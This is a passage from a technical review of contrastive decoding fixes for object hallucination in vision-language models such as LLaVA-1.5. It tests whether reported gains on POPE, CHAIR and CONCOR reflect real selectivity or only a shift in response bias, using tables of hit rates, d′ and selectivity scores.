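Here τ sets how close they must be. Neither control uses an altered pass. The table shows accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MSCOCO with greedy decoding and, in brackets, the implied false-alarm rate. The hit rate is almost the same in all three settings, so it appears only once.

| | Hit rate | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 76% | 87.1% (2.1%) | 85.8% (4.6%) | 83.6% (9.0%) |
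| VCD | 85% | 88.6% (7.8%) | 86.2% (12.6%) | 81.9% (21.2%) |
| SID | 80% | 87.9% (4.5%) | 85.1% (10.0%) | 82.3% (15.6%) |
| Prompt favoring yes | 78% | 87.6% (2.6%) | 86.2% (5.4%) | 83.7% (10.3%) |
| Close calls become yes | 84% | 89.6% (4.6%) | 87.3% (9.2%) | 83.6% (16.5%) |

The close-calls rule was more accurate than VCD in every setting, and found nearly as many real objects with fewer hallucinations. It also beat VCD in every MSCOCO setting on the two other models that Yin and colleagues tested, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen-VL, though once by only 0.1 points. Across the nine combinations of model and setting, the prompt beat VCD four times, tied once and lost four times. It beat SID in eight.

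The controls did worse on datasets where the models leaned less towards "no". On A-OKVQA's adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 80.3% with no fix, 79.4% with VCD and about 75% with either control. Yin and colleagues describe the controls as comparable to contrastive decoding here too, but that is hard to square with a gap of more than four points. The controls raised the share of "yes" answers to 67% or 68%, while VCD raised it to 56%. A good sham control should match the side effect in size as well as direction, and these controls did not always match its size.

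Yin and colleagues overstate their case when they call VCD's gains "entirely unrelated" to reducing hallucination. Matching VCD's score with a sham method shows that the score doesn't distinguish the two methods. VCD's correction may still carry some useful information about the image along with the push towards yes. To test that, researchers need to keep the average push and remove the rest of the correction.

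### Adding the same number to every question

Bendre and colleagues did this for LLaVA-1.5-7B. On a yes/no question, a contrastive correction adds a single number to z_yes − z_no, and it can single out hallucinations only if that number varies from one question to the next. They therefore replaced each method's correction with its own average over all 9,000 MSCOCO questions:

| | Average correction | Accuracy with the actual correction | Accuracy with the average on every question |
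|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +1.23 | 85.04% | 86.48% |
| SID | +0.63 | 85.89% | 86.43% |
| ICD | −0.25 | 85.04% | 84.93% |

Greedy decoding without a fix scored 85.49%. With VCD, applying the average correction to every question scored 1.4 points higher than applying each question's own correction. Only the variation between questions could depend on the image, and it made the answers worse overall. The same was true of SID, by half a point. ICD's variation helped, but by only about ten answers out of 9,000.

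They also tried constants from −6 to +6 to find the one with the highest accuracy. The best was +0.84, which gave 86.86%, higher than any of the three methods. If "yes" and "no" share all the probability, adding 0.84 means answering yes whenever "yes" has a probability of at least 30%. This is also what Yin and colleagues' close-calls rule does, since a threshold of τ has the same effect as adding

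ln[(1 + τ) / (1 − τ)]

to the difference between the logits. So two groups tested the same simple change, apparently without noticing, and both found that it beat VCD on MSCOCO.

The 86.86% figure is somewhat inflated because Bendre and colleagues chose the constant on the same questions they used to score it. A single constant can't overfit 9,000 questions by much, so the larger concern is that it works only on this dataset. On GQA's adversarial questions, the close-calls rule cut LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 80.9% to 76.4%. The comparison with VCD's own average is fairer because nobody chose +1.23 to maximize accuracy.

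### Sensitivity and criterion

The signal detection measures d′ and c are a more general way to separate a change in bias from a real improvement. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains that they come from a model of an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. In POPE, the model would have some amount of evidence for a chair in each picture. The evidence is usually stronger when there is a chair, but some pictures without a chair give more evidence than some pictures with one, so any threshold causes some false alarms and some misses.

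In this model, d′, or sensitivity, is the distance between the two groups' averages in units of their spread, and c, the criterion, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but does not change d′. A fix that removed a misleading prior should instead lower the evidence for absent objects without lowering it for present ones, which would increase d′.

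The theory also predicts how much accuracy a model could gain from a better threshold. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, the best possible accuracy is

Φ(d′ / 2)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. A d′ of 2.0 corresponds to 84%, for example, in a conversion table in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*. LLaVA-1.5-7B's greedy d′ of 2.31 corresponds to 87.6%, and it scored 85.5% because its threshold was too high. About two points of accuracy were therefore available without any improvement in what the model could tell from the image. The best constant recovered 1.4 of them.

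*CONCOR* reports hit and false-alarm rates for four contrastive methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, again using the 9,000 MSCOCO questions. They give these values:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 74.4% | 8.1% | 2.05 | 0.37 |
| VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% | 1.99 | 0.27 |
| ICD | 72.9% | 7.0% | 2.08 | 0.43 |
| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 2.13 | 0.28 |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 2.18 | 0.38 |

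VCD seems only to have lowered the threshold, since its hit rate rose but its d′ did not. SID lowered the threshold by about the same amount but also had a slightly higher d′, so the lower threshold explains only part of its gain. AvisC barely changed the threshold. Its hit rate rose while its false-alarm rate fell, which a threshold shift alone cannot produce.

However, less random decoding can also raise the hit rate and cut the false-alarm rate. *CONCOR* sampled these answers and doesn't specify whether the plausibility constraint was on. The constraint alone could account for a change of this size. In Yin and colleagues' sampled runs on the MSCOCO questions, it raised LLaVA-1.5's average hit rate from 73.4% to 75.2% and cut its false-alarm rate from 9.3% to 7.6%. Those changes raise d′ by 0.16, from 1.95 to 2.11, compared with a gain of 0.13 for AvisC.

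Greedy decoding removes this uncertainty. Bendre and colleagues' greedy results imply a d′ of 2.31 with no fix, 2.08 with VCD, 2.23 with SID and 2.32 with ICD. SID no longer has an advantage in sensitivity, and plain greedy decoding has a higher d′ than any of the methods in the *CONCOR* table. Bendre and colleagues didn't test AvisC, so its gain may be real.

Small differences in d′ also call for caution because the formula assumes that the evidence for present objects and for absent objects follows two bell curves of equal width. If the widths differ, moving the threshold changes d′ even though the model is no better or worse at telling present objects from absent ones. The close-calls rule only moves the threshold, so it can be used to check this assumption. On the adversarial MSCOCO questions, the rule lowered d′ from 2.05 to 1.96 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 2.18 to 2.02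 for the 13-billion one. The assumption is therefore slightly wrong here, and any push towards yes looks like a loss of sensitivity. This could easily explain VCD's drop of 0.06 in the *CONCOR* figures.

*Represented but misread* (2026) reports similar limits in text-only models. Its experiments deliberately changed the models' bias, for example by telling them how common one answer was. This should have left d′ unchanged, but d′ shifted by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where no condition had extreme response rates, the criterion moved reliably every time, while d′ moved reliably in only three. Signal detection theory therefore detects changes in bias well, but a difference of about 0.1 in d′ isn't strong evidence of an improvement. The comparison with a constant is safer because it doesn't assume bell curves.

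### Models and fixes that lean the other way

Some models lean towards "no" on MSCOCO, as LLaVA-1.5 does, while others lean towards "yes". In Neuhaus and Hein's results, PaliGemma-3B averaged 340 misses and 46 false alarms per setting, while InternVL2.5-26B-MPO averaged 61 misses and 311 false alarms. Making both models say "yes" more often would probably raise PaliGemma's score and lower InternVL's, whatever had caused their hallucinations. With the corrected labels, PaliGemma's misses fell to 157 and InternVL's to about 3.

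Newer models can also have more trouble with absent objects than with present ones. *To See or To Please* (2026) includes a small POPE test (200 questions per setting) in which Qwen3-VL-32B scored 91.5% on random questions and 81.5% on adversarial ones. The settings differ only in how POPE chooses the absent objects, so most of the drop probably comes from the model wrongly saying yes to more of them, and making such a model say yes more often would not help.

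Some fixes make models say yes less often. *CAST* (2026) describes a method that steers attention using patterns from captioning. On POPE's popular questions, it cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's false alarms from 274 to 120 but raised its misses from 140 to 223. Before the change, hallucinations made up two-thirds of the model's errors, compared with a fifth in Bendre and colleagues' run. A higher threshold for saying yes doesn't fully explain the result, since d′, which measures how well the model tells present objects from absent ones, also rose from about 2.23 to 2.45. Part of the improvement could come from less random decoding, because the unmodified model scored 1,360 hits in the popular setting and 1,340 in the random one. The questions about present objects should be the same in both settings, and greedy decoding would normally give the same answers.

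A shift in response bias can lower false alarms just as easily as it can raise hits. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) reports nine corrections that all suppress "yes" on the adversarial questions. The precision and recall of the one that used VCD's noise imply that hallucinations fell from about 182 to 123 out of 1,500, but suppressing "yes" uniformly reduced them further, to about 92. None of the nine beat the original F1 of 0.822, because each lost too many hits. The noise-based correction removed about a third of the hallucinations, but accuracy stayed at about 83.1% and F1, POPE's main score, fell to 0.817.

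### Naming more or fewer objects in captions

Captions have no yes rate, but a model can still name objects more or less readily, so a CHAIR score should be reported with recall.

Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested six methods on three models and reported recall alongside CHAIR. VCD and M3ID are contrastive methods. CAAC and AGLA adjust how the model attends to the image, and CEI and AFTER alter its internal states. Each model described 500 MSCOCO images. The table shows the percentage of captions with a hallucinated object and the percentage of real objects that the captions mentioned:

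| | LLaVA-NeXT: hallucinated | LLaVA-NeXT: recall | LLaVA-1.5: hallucinated | LLaVA-1.5: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 33.0 | 64.7 | 46.6 | 79.6 |
| VCD | 42.6 | 69.9 | 53.8 | 80.0 |
| M3ID | 40.8 | 65.2 | 56.2 | 82.2 |
| CAAC | 30.0 | 64.8 | 38.2 | 74.4 |
| CEI | 30.6 | 64.5 | 31.0 | 68.6 |
| AGLA | 29.6 | 59.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |
| AFTER | 25.8 | 62.9 | 39.6 | 76.5 |

Hallucination and recall tend to rise and fall together. Their correlation is 0.73 across the seven rows for LLaVA-NeXT, and about 0.90 and 0.79 in Fazli and colleagues' figures for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Seven points are very few for a correlation, but the pattern appears in all three models. Fazli and colleagues call it "risk suppression", meaning that a method makes fewer false claims by making fewer claims overall.

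A model can name fewer objects even as its captions get longer, so a check on caption length alone can miss the change. AFTER gave LLaVA-NeXT its lowest hallucination rate while lengthening its average caption from 173 to 216 tokens. Recall fell slightly, so the longer captions did not include more of the real objects.

By contrast, VCD and M3ID increased hallucination on all three models, and they also raised recall on the two LLaVA models. This resembles VCD's effect on POPE, where the model found more real objects but also reported more absent ones. Fazli and colleagues attribute the result to "hyper-loquacity", but that doesn't fit InstructBLIP. With VCD, its recall fell from 75.7% to 74.8% while the share of its captions with a hallucination rose from 50.8% to 59.2%.

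Lower recall could mean that the successful methods only made the models more cautious. CEI, which had the largest effect on LLaVA-1.5, reduced the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated from 14.8% to 9.5%. Dropping objects at random would have left that share unchanged. By a rough estimate, the captions lost about 14% of their real objects and nearly half of their hallucinated ones. But a stricter threshold for naming objects would have a similar effect, because the objects a model is least sure of are more likely to be wrong. To test whether CEI did more than make the model cautious, researchers would have to compare it with an unmodified model that left out its least probable objects until recall fell by the same amount.

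There are a few exceptions to the trade-off. CAAC reduced LLaVA-NeXT's hallucinated captions by three percentage points with no loss of recall, although that is only 15 captions. On AMBER, AFTER reduced LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 31.3% to 30.3% and raised its coverage of real objects from 48.7% to 51.4%. Part of AFTER was trained on AMBER, so these gains may not carry over to other images. The comparison between AGLA and the unmodified models is also slightly uneven, because AGLA's code samples by default and the unmodified models used greedy decoding.

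Fazli and colleagues also gave the models 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMStar, a benchmark of perception and reasoning that excludes questions a model could answer without the image. Scores should have risen if the fixes had improved the models' use of images in general, but each method raised the average on at most two of the three models. VCD raised LLaVA-NeXT's score from 33.6% to 35.2% and lowered InstructBLIP's from 32.0% to 28.5%. The models are weak at such questions, and random guessing would score about 25%, so the test might miss a modest improvement. It also covers much more than objects, and a fix could reduce object hallucination without helping a model with mathematics.

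### How earlier words affect later objects

A contrastive method changes every word of a caption, including the ones that don't name objects. *CONCOR* examined 500 detailed descriptions and found that all five methods it tested made LLaVA-1.5 use more descriptive words, such as adjectives and numbers. These extra words could affect which objects the model names later, even if the correction did nothing useful when the model chose those objects.

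To test this, the benchmark's designers took 120 images for which the model had written a first sentence with no hallucinations. In separate runs, they added each of two passages after that sentence and let the unmodified model continue. One passage was bland, and the other described the scene as bright, vivid and richly detailed and listed several colors, but named no new objects. They then cut the two continuations for each image to the same length.

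| | Bland passage | Descriptive passage |
|---|---|---|
| Objects mentioned | 135 | 195 |
| Hallucinated objects | 32 | 47 |
| Share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated | 23.7% | 24.1% |
| Continuations with a hallucination | 20.0% | 31.7% |

After the descriptive passage, the model named 44% more objects and got almost the same proportion wrong. The share of continuations with a hallucination rose by more than half, because each continuation had more chances to include one. A change of wording, without any fix, produced the same trade-off as in Fazli and colleagues' results.

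The test used only one passage of each kind, and the bland one may have discouraged the model from naming objects because it described the caption as continuing without "specific details, or new visual information". The difference could therefore come from either passage.

The same mechanism can make a fix look worse than it is. AvisC slightly increased the share of hallucinated responses on AMBER, from 46.4% to 48.0%, despite having the best d′ in the POPE results. In *CONCOR*, the unmodified model's hallucination rate was 23.3% when it continued text that AvisC had begun and 21.3% when it continued its own. Openings from VCD, ICD and SID raised the rate to about 22.5%. AvisC's poor AMBER score may therefore come partly from how its captions begin, and less from how it chooses between real and absent objects.

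## Whether the correction singles out hallucinated objects

A benchmark score combines the effects of the contrastive correction with those of the plausibility constraint, random sampling and the rest of the wording. Researchers can isolate the correction by comparing the scores that words receive in the normal and altered passes, before any further processing. The difference shows which words the correction favors.

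*MAD* (2026), a paper on a related decoding method, states the usual premise that when noise degrades the image, words for real objects should lose much of their score, while hallucinated words should keep roughly the same score. Subtraction then favors the real objects. *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (2025) uses a different picture for the altered pass and credits the subtraction with "precise elimination of language priors". But its formal analysis begins by dividing all plausible words into those that relate to the image and those that come from language priors. This assumes the premise and excludes the possibility that the model misreads the image.

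### Comparing false and true yes answers

Bendre and colleagues tested whether corrections single out hallucinated objects, using LLaVA-1.5-7B's greedy answers to POPE's 9,000 MSCOCO questions. Among the yes answers, which included about 260 hallucinations and 3,453 hits, they measured how much each method's correction changed z_yes − z_no. A selective correction should reduce this difference for hallucinations and leave it unchanged for hits.

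Their selectivity score is the probability that the correction pushes a randomly chosen hallucination further from "yes" than it pushes a randomly chosen hit. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| | Selectivity | Average push on hallucinations | Average push on hits | Hallucinations pushed further towards yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
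| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's score is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.55. ICD shifts most hallucinations in the right direction, but a shift of 0.17 would rarely change an answer because the median gap between "yes" and "no" was 3.16.

SID's correction distinguishes hallucinations from hits clearly better than chance. Bendre and colleagues discount this because SID pushes both groups towards "yes" and only pushes hallucinations less. However, changing the threshold for answering "yes" would offset the average push. Subtracting 2.36 from every correction would leave an average push of −0.75 on hallucinations and +0.75 on hits, so the correction contains some information about whether the object is there.

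That information may not be new, though. Suppose an altered pass gave the same answers as the normal pass with half the confidence. The correction would then be half the original gap between "yes" and "no". If the model was usually more confident about its hits, this correction would score above 0.5, but it could never change a greedy answer. SID may work partly like this, which would help explain why replacing its corrections with their average raised accuracy.

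Bendre and colleagues also report that whether an answer was a hallucination explains less than 3% of the variation in any method's correction. This is less damaging than it sounds, because only 7% of the yes answers were hallucinations, and such a small group can't account for much of the total variation. If the corrections in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a selectivity of 0.69 would correspond to about 3% of the variation, and even 0.89 to only about 16%.

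### Would the test have detected a selective correction?

A result near 0.5 could also mean that the test was too crude. To check this, Bendre and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer of LLaVA-1.5. Each probe used a weighted sum of that layer's internal values to predict whether the named object was in the image. By layer 8 of 32, the probe ranked a present object above an absent one 95.8% of the time. The model therefore had most of the information that a selective correction would need.

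They then used the probe to build an artificial correction, which they call an oracle:

push = −(1 − p)

Here p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the object is present. The oracle pushes strongly against "yes" when the object is probably absent and very little when it is probably present. Its selectivity was 0.885 to 0.889, so the test does give a high score to a selective correction. The selectivity is probably below 1 because the probe makes some of the same mistakes as the model.

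To find the smallest effect the test could detect, they added increasing amounts of selective correction to VCD's own corrections. The test detected an addition of just 0.15, while VCD's corrections averaged 3.64 in size. It would therefore have detected even a small selective component, so VCD's score is good evidence that its corrections had almost none on these questions.

Bendre and colleagues also traced the correction through the network's layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's internal state, as if the network stopped there. VCD's average push on hallucinations was close to zero up to layer 12, rose to +17.88 at layer 19, and fell to +3.32 by the output. A probe could already predict by layer 12 which questions about absent objects the model would get wrong. Bendre and colleagues acknowledge that the late peak doesn't prove that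 the correction doesn't use this information, because each layer builds on the ones before it. The readings from the middle layers are also approximate, since the model normally applies the output step only at the end.

They suggest that the corrections fail because the altered pass still encodes whether the object is present, so subtraction cancels that information. This fits ICD, whose altered pass receives the full image, and a probe on that pass scored 0.940. It fits VCD and SID less well. Probes on their altered passes scored only 0.777 and 0.799, which means those passes had lost much of the information, so some of it should have survived the subtraction.

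The 96.5% figure suggests another explanation for VCD's failure. Nearly every hallucinated "yes" became weaker when noise covered the image, but the premise requires hallucinations to keep their scores. The noise may have hidden the table that led the model to expect a chair, or the stool that it mistook for one. Noise also made LLaVA-1.5 less likely to say yes in general, so the figure doesn't establish which of these happened.

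### Real and hallucinated words in captions

For captions, Bendre and colleagues checked whether each correction raised or lowered the scores of object words. Among the words that ended up in the captions, all three methods raised the scores of hallucinated objects more often than they lowered them on all three models.

This result has a selection problem. The words appear to come from captions written with the correction switched on, so hallucinations that the correction suppressed would be missing from the count. It is like judging a spam filter only by the spam that reaches the inbox. An appendix gives a fairer test, which covers all the object words among the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step:

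| | Hallucinated words raised, in the caption | Hallucinated words raised, in the top ten | Average correction in the top ten: real | Average correction in the top ten: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, VCD | 66.5% | 49.7% | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5, SID | 51.1% | 38.8% | +0.51 | −0.19 |
| LLaVA-1.5, ICD | 69.0% | 63.8% | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, VCD | 51.1% | 39.0% | −0.33 | −0.25 |
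| Qwen2.5-VL, SID | 61.3% | 51.9% | +0.57 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, ICD | 53.9% | about 50% | +0.11 | +0.09 |
| InternVL3, VCD | 68.3% | 45.9% | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| InternVL3, SID | 87.6% | 56.2% | +1.08 | +0.43 |
| InternVL3, ICD | 61.5% | 49.7% | +0.01 | +0.06 |

In every row, the share of hallucinated words whose score rose is lower among the candidates, and it clearly exceeds half in only three of the nine rows. Bendre and colleagues accept that SID shows the intended pattern on LLaVA-1.5, where it raised the scores of 58.7% of real objects and lowered the scores of 61.2% of hallucinated ones. They treat the other rows as failures because the correction mostly moved the scores of both kinds of word in the same direction.

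A correction singles out hallucinated objects if it raises the scores of real objects relative to hallucinated ones, even if both scores rise. SID favors real objects in this way on all three models, by 0.34 to 0.70 on average, while VCD and ICD show almost no difference between the two. These averages combine words from different points in different captions, so they don't show how often SID favors a real object over a hallucinated one at the same point.

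VCD's corrections are also far smaller in captions than on yes/no questions. One reason may be that the altered pass receives the caption so far, which the model wrote from the clean image. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (Shen, Wu and Rajan, 2026) gives the example of "Nintendo Wii console". Once the model has written the first piece of the name, it can predict most of the rest with little information from the image.

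Shen and colleagues measured how much heavy image noise changed the probability of each object word in descriptions of 500 MSCOCO images by a fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5. For most of the real objects and most of the hallucinated ones, the probability changed by no more than about a quarter. They infer that the hallucinations in this group come mainly from the process of generating language. But most of the correctly named objects also hardly depended on the image when the model named them, so weak dependence is a poor sign that an object is hallucinated.

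Cho and Kim (2025), in *Revisit What You See*, looked at the points where a model hallucinates. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe 500 images, then ran the same captions through it without the visual tokens. At each step they compared the highest score among real objects with the highest among absent ones. Across all 88,706 tokens, the image shifted this comparison toward real objects by 5.1 on average. At the 190 hallucinated words they could analyze, the average shift was only 0.5, and the median was slightly negative and not statistically significant. A correction based on removing the image could therefore favor real objects in general but do little where the model is about to hallucinate.

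Contrastive decoding also doesn't seem to stop hallucination from getting worse over a long caption. *First Logit Boosting* (Ha, Baek and So, 2026) tracked real and hallucinated objects under VCD, ICD and M3ID. With all three methods, words for hallucinated objects gained strength as the captions got longer, while words for real objects lost it.

### Replacing the correction with random noise

Bendre and colleagues also replaced the correction with random numbers and kept the plausibility constraint. The numbers came from a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the corrections they had recorded for each method. The table compares the results for LLaVA-1.5 with those for the constraint alone and for greedy decoding:

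| | Captions with a hallucination | Hallucinated share of objects |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | 57.2% | 17.4% |
| Noise matched to VCD | 51.4% | 14.1% |
| SID | 51.8% | 15.0% |
| Noise matched to SID | 51.5% | 15.0% |
| Constraint alone | 53.4% | 16.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 13.9% |

They conclude that the correction carries no signal specific to hallucination. How much the test can show depends on how they drew the noise, which they describe ambiguously as sampled "independently at each generation step". If the program drew one number per step and added it to every token's score, the noise had no effect, because adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the softmax output. The control would then be identical to using the constraint alone.

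If each token had its own random number, the noise matched to VCD would still have had little effect. Ordinary sampling is equivalent to adding random (Gumbel) noise with a standard deviation of about 1.28 to every logit and picking the highest. The noise matched to VCD has a standard deviation of 0.38, so adding it raises the total standard deviation by only about 4%. The noise matched to SID has a standard deviation of 0.85 and raises the total by about 20%, which should make captions slightly worse.

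The noise scored somewhat better than the constraint alone, although under either reading it should have scored about the same or slightly worse. With 500 images, the difference of about two points in the share of captions could easily be chance. The object-level score of 14.1% is more surprising because it nearly matches greedy decoding. There may have been some other difference between the runs.

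The constraint-only test had already shown that VCD's correction makes captions worse, so the noise control adds little. SID's correction tied with noise, which means that any useful information in it didn't improve the caption score. The tie doesn't show that the correction contained no useful information.

### Real objects against absent ones

*CONCOR* measures the correction more directly. It uses 2,000 MSCOCO images, each with a multiple-choice question that lists one real object and four absent ones. Two of the absent objects fit the picture, one doesn't, and one is random. For an image with a backpack, a book, a cell phone and a knife, the correct answer is "backpack" and the wrong ones are "person", "dining table", "zebra" and "sink".

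For a real object g and an absent object h, the benchmark's measure is

margin = [z(g) − z′(g)] − [z(h) − z′(h)]

with z and z′ again the scores in the normal and altered passes. This is the comparison from the vase and the chair, and a positive margin means that the correction favors the real object. In practice, the program reads the scores of the answer letters A to E. It asks each question five times with the options in different positions and averages the results, so that a preference for a particular letter doesn't affect the margin. The margin for a question compares the real object with the average of the four absent ones.

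These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the model's accuracy at the usual contrast strength of 1 and at 3:

| | Questions where the correction favors the real object | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Accuracy at strength 1 | Accuracy at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | | | | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
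| SID | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

Tripling the correction strength helps ICD and AvisC, which nearly always favor the real object, but hurts VCD and SID. SID corrects the most errors, but its mistakes are also large, and a stronger correction makes them worse. When SID turned a right answer into a wrong one, it moved the scores toward the wrong object by an average of 2.28, compared with 0.81 for AvisC and 0.35 for ICD.

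AvisC also shows why counting raised and lowered words can mislead. Where it corrected an error, it raised the strongest absent object by an average of 16.16, which Bendre and colleagues' method would count as an amplified hallucination. But it raised the real object by 17.44, so the real object gained 1.28 relative to the absent one.

*CONCOR* found the same ranking of the four methods by average margin after deleting 10% or 20% of the image labels, and also when using pictures from two other datasets. The ranking was less stable across models. On InstructBLIP-13B, ICD favored the real object on only 5.6% of these questions, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%, although Wang and colleagues designed ICD mainly for InstructBLIP. SID and AvisC had positive average margins on all four models.

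A positive margin still doesn't guarantee a useful correction. Suppose a model gives the real object a score of 2.0, one absent object 2.5 and the other three −1.0 each, and the altered pass halves every score. The real object gains 1.0, while the absent ones change by an average of −0.06, so the margin is strongly positive. But the correction has only enlarged the existing differences between scores. The absent object that started at 2.5 gains 1.25, and its lead over the real object grows from 0.5 to 0.75.

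Exaggerating preferences can still raise accuracy here, because the program sampled its answers and exaggeration makes it choose the top-ranked answer more often. This might explain some of the benefit of a stronger correction for ICD, whose altered pass still receives the whole image. *CONCOR* doesn't include a greedy baseline, so it is unclear how many errors were corrected by better rankings and how many by less random choices.

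### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the two groups compared. *CONCOR* compares real and absent objects in the same image, while Bendre and colleagues compare yes answers to questions about many images. Suppose a correction adds 5 to a real object and 4 to an absent one in one image, and 2 and 1 in another. It adds 1 more to the real object in both images, so it would have a perfect positive rate in *CONCOR*. But it also adds more to the absent object in the first image than to the real object in the second. Bendre and colleagues' measure would therefore give a selectivity of only 0.75, and more variation between images would bring it closer to 0.5.

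The two groups also looked at different cases. The hallucinations that Bendre and colleagues studied all came from questions that LLaVA-1.5 had got wrong, while *CONCOR* includes the 71% of questions that the model got right without help. Cho and Kim's results suggest that this difference matters, since they found that the image favored real objects overall but not where the model hallucinated. Choosing between five named objects may also draw on different information from deciding whether a single object is present.

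Both studies provide evidence that VCD does not single out hallucinated objects. Its correction separates false from true yes answers no better than chance, favors the real object on fewer than half of *CONCOR*'s questions for the same model, and makes captions worse. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, the one partial exception, VCD favored the real object on 60.8% of the questions, but accuracy still fell from 87.2% to 85.1%.

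Bendre and colleagues' claim of no signal is too strong for SID. Their data show a selectivity of 0.691 and corrections that favor real objects in captions on three models, and *CONCOR* finds a positive margin on about three-quarters of the questions. The signal may still be too unreliable to help much, and some of it may duplicate the model's own confidence. Bendre and colleagues didn't test AvisC, the method with the most consistent correction.

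### How well the difference predicts a hallucination

*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison to detect hallucinations. Its method, SAFE, takes each word's log-probability with the image and subtracts its log-probability without visual information. It penalizes words for which the difference is small, on the assumption that they come from language priors.

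This difference predicted hallucinated words with a score of 0.588 in captions for 50 MSCOCO images and 0.574 in captions for 100 images, where 0.5 is again chance. The difference averaged 0.211 for other words and 0.185 for hallucinated ones, so the two groups overlap almost completely.

Two ordinary measures of the model's uncertainty would have done slightly better than SAFE, which scored 0.588, if their predictions had been reversed. They scored 0.380 and 0.401, but a score below 0.5 can still be useful, because reversing the predictions turns these scores into 0.620 and 0.599. Zhao and colleagues compare the scores without reversing them and conclude that their own measure is better.

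The test on 100 images also compared 115 hallucinated words with 9,282 others of every kind. Many of those others, such as "the", barely depend on the image, so the difference may identify hallucinations better among object words alone. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) restricts the comparison to object words, in descriptions of 1,000 images. Its measure, based on the model's attention to the image, scored 0.766 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 0.749 for the best earlier method. These results aren't directly comparable with SAFE's, but they show that real and hallucinated objects differ inside the model by more than SAFE's score would suggest.

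Despite its weak signal, SAFE scored 3.55 on MMHal-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, while the best alternative scored 1.69. Zhao and colleagues advise caution because a single AI judge graded only 96 answers and may have given SAFE higher scores for its more conservative style. They also describe their measure as a heuristic and don't claim that it identifies a cause.

### What a selective correction would measure

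Even a perfectly selective correction would not show that the method had subtracted a language prior. If a score is the sum of evidence and prior, e + p, and the altered pass removes only the evidence, the correction is e, which doesn't depend on the prior. For example, a model with no language prior might correctly detect a dog and a cup, with evidence of +4 and +3, and mistake a stool for a chair, with evidence of +0.5. The correction would raise the chair's score the least, so it would be perfectly selective even though the error came entirely from perception.

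A negative correction would be more informative, because then only the prior in that sum could have produced the hallucination. In Bendre and colleagues' results, VCD's correction was negative for only 3.5% of the hallucinated "yes" answers. If the noisy image isolates the prior as intended, the prior was decisive in very few of these hallucinations. But noise may also remove expectations that depend on the scene, or make the model answer "no" more often. If so, the noisy image doesn't isolate the prior, and VCD's success can't show what the prior contributed.

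An altered pass can also contain effects that are not language priors under any definition. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) examines prompts that tell a model to abstain when the image doesn't support an answer. The altered pass normally receives the same instruction, so subtraction can also weaken the model's tendency to follow it. The paper therefore calculates the effects of the instruction and the image separately. On four of five models, adding the image's effect improved on the instruction alone, mainly by recovering answers that the image supported. In AvisC, the altered pass keeps the visual tokens that receive unusually high attention and sets the others to zero, so the subtracted signal is at least partly visual.

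Fixes that don't use an altered pass can also be selective. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) studied RLAIF-V, a version of LLaVA-1.5 that its developers trained further using another AI's judgments of its answers. RLAIF-V mentioned fewer real objects than the original, so Lee stopped the original's captions earlier until it mentioned the same share of them. Early stopping reproduced about 60% of RLAIF-V's improvement. At equal recall, on two sets of 500 images, the share of object mentions that were hallucinated was still 4.3 to 5.0 percentage points lower for RLAIF-V. The training had made the model better at leaving out false objects while keeping real ones. It could have done so by weakening a prior, improving the model's use of the image, or making it more cautious about the objects it was least sure of.

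## Evidence about language priors that does not depend on a fix

VCD does very little when a question assumes that a missing object is there. Using both halves of their HalluScope benchmark, Khayatan and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B about details of absent objects. The model rejected the false assumption 5.9% of the time without VCD and 7.7% with it. When the researchers simply asked whether those objects were in the image, the model correctly denied them 58.5% of the time. The wording had a large effect that VCD failed to counteract, so the failure of the fix does not show that the wording hardly mattered.

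The success or failure of a fix therefore can't settle whether the proposed cause is right. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, only together with the assumptions that connect it to the result. For VCD, those assumptions include that the noise isolates the prior, that the correction is strong enough, and that the plausibility constraint leaves the right answer in place. VCD also assumes that evidence and prior add together in the logits, so that subtraction can separate them. Finally, the benchmark score has to improve when hallucinations fall, even if the model also misses more objects.

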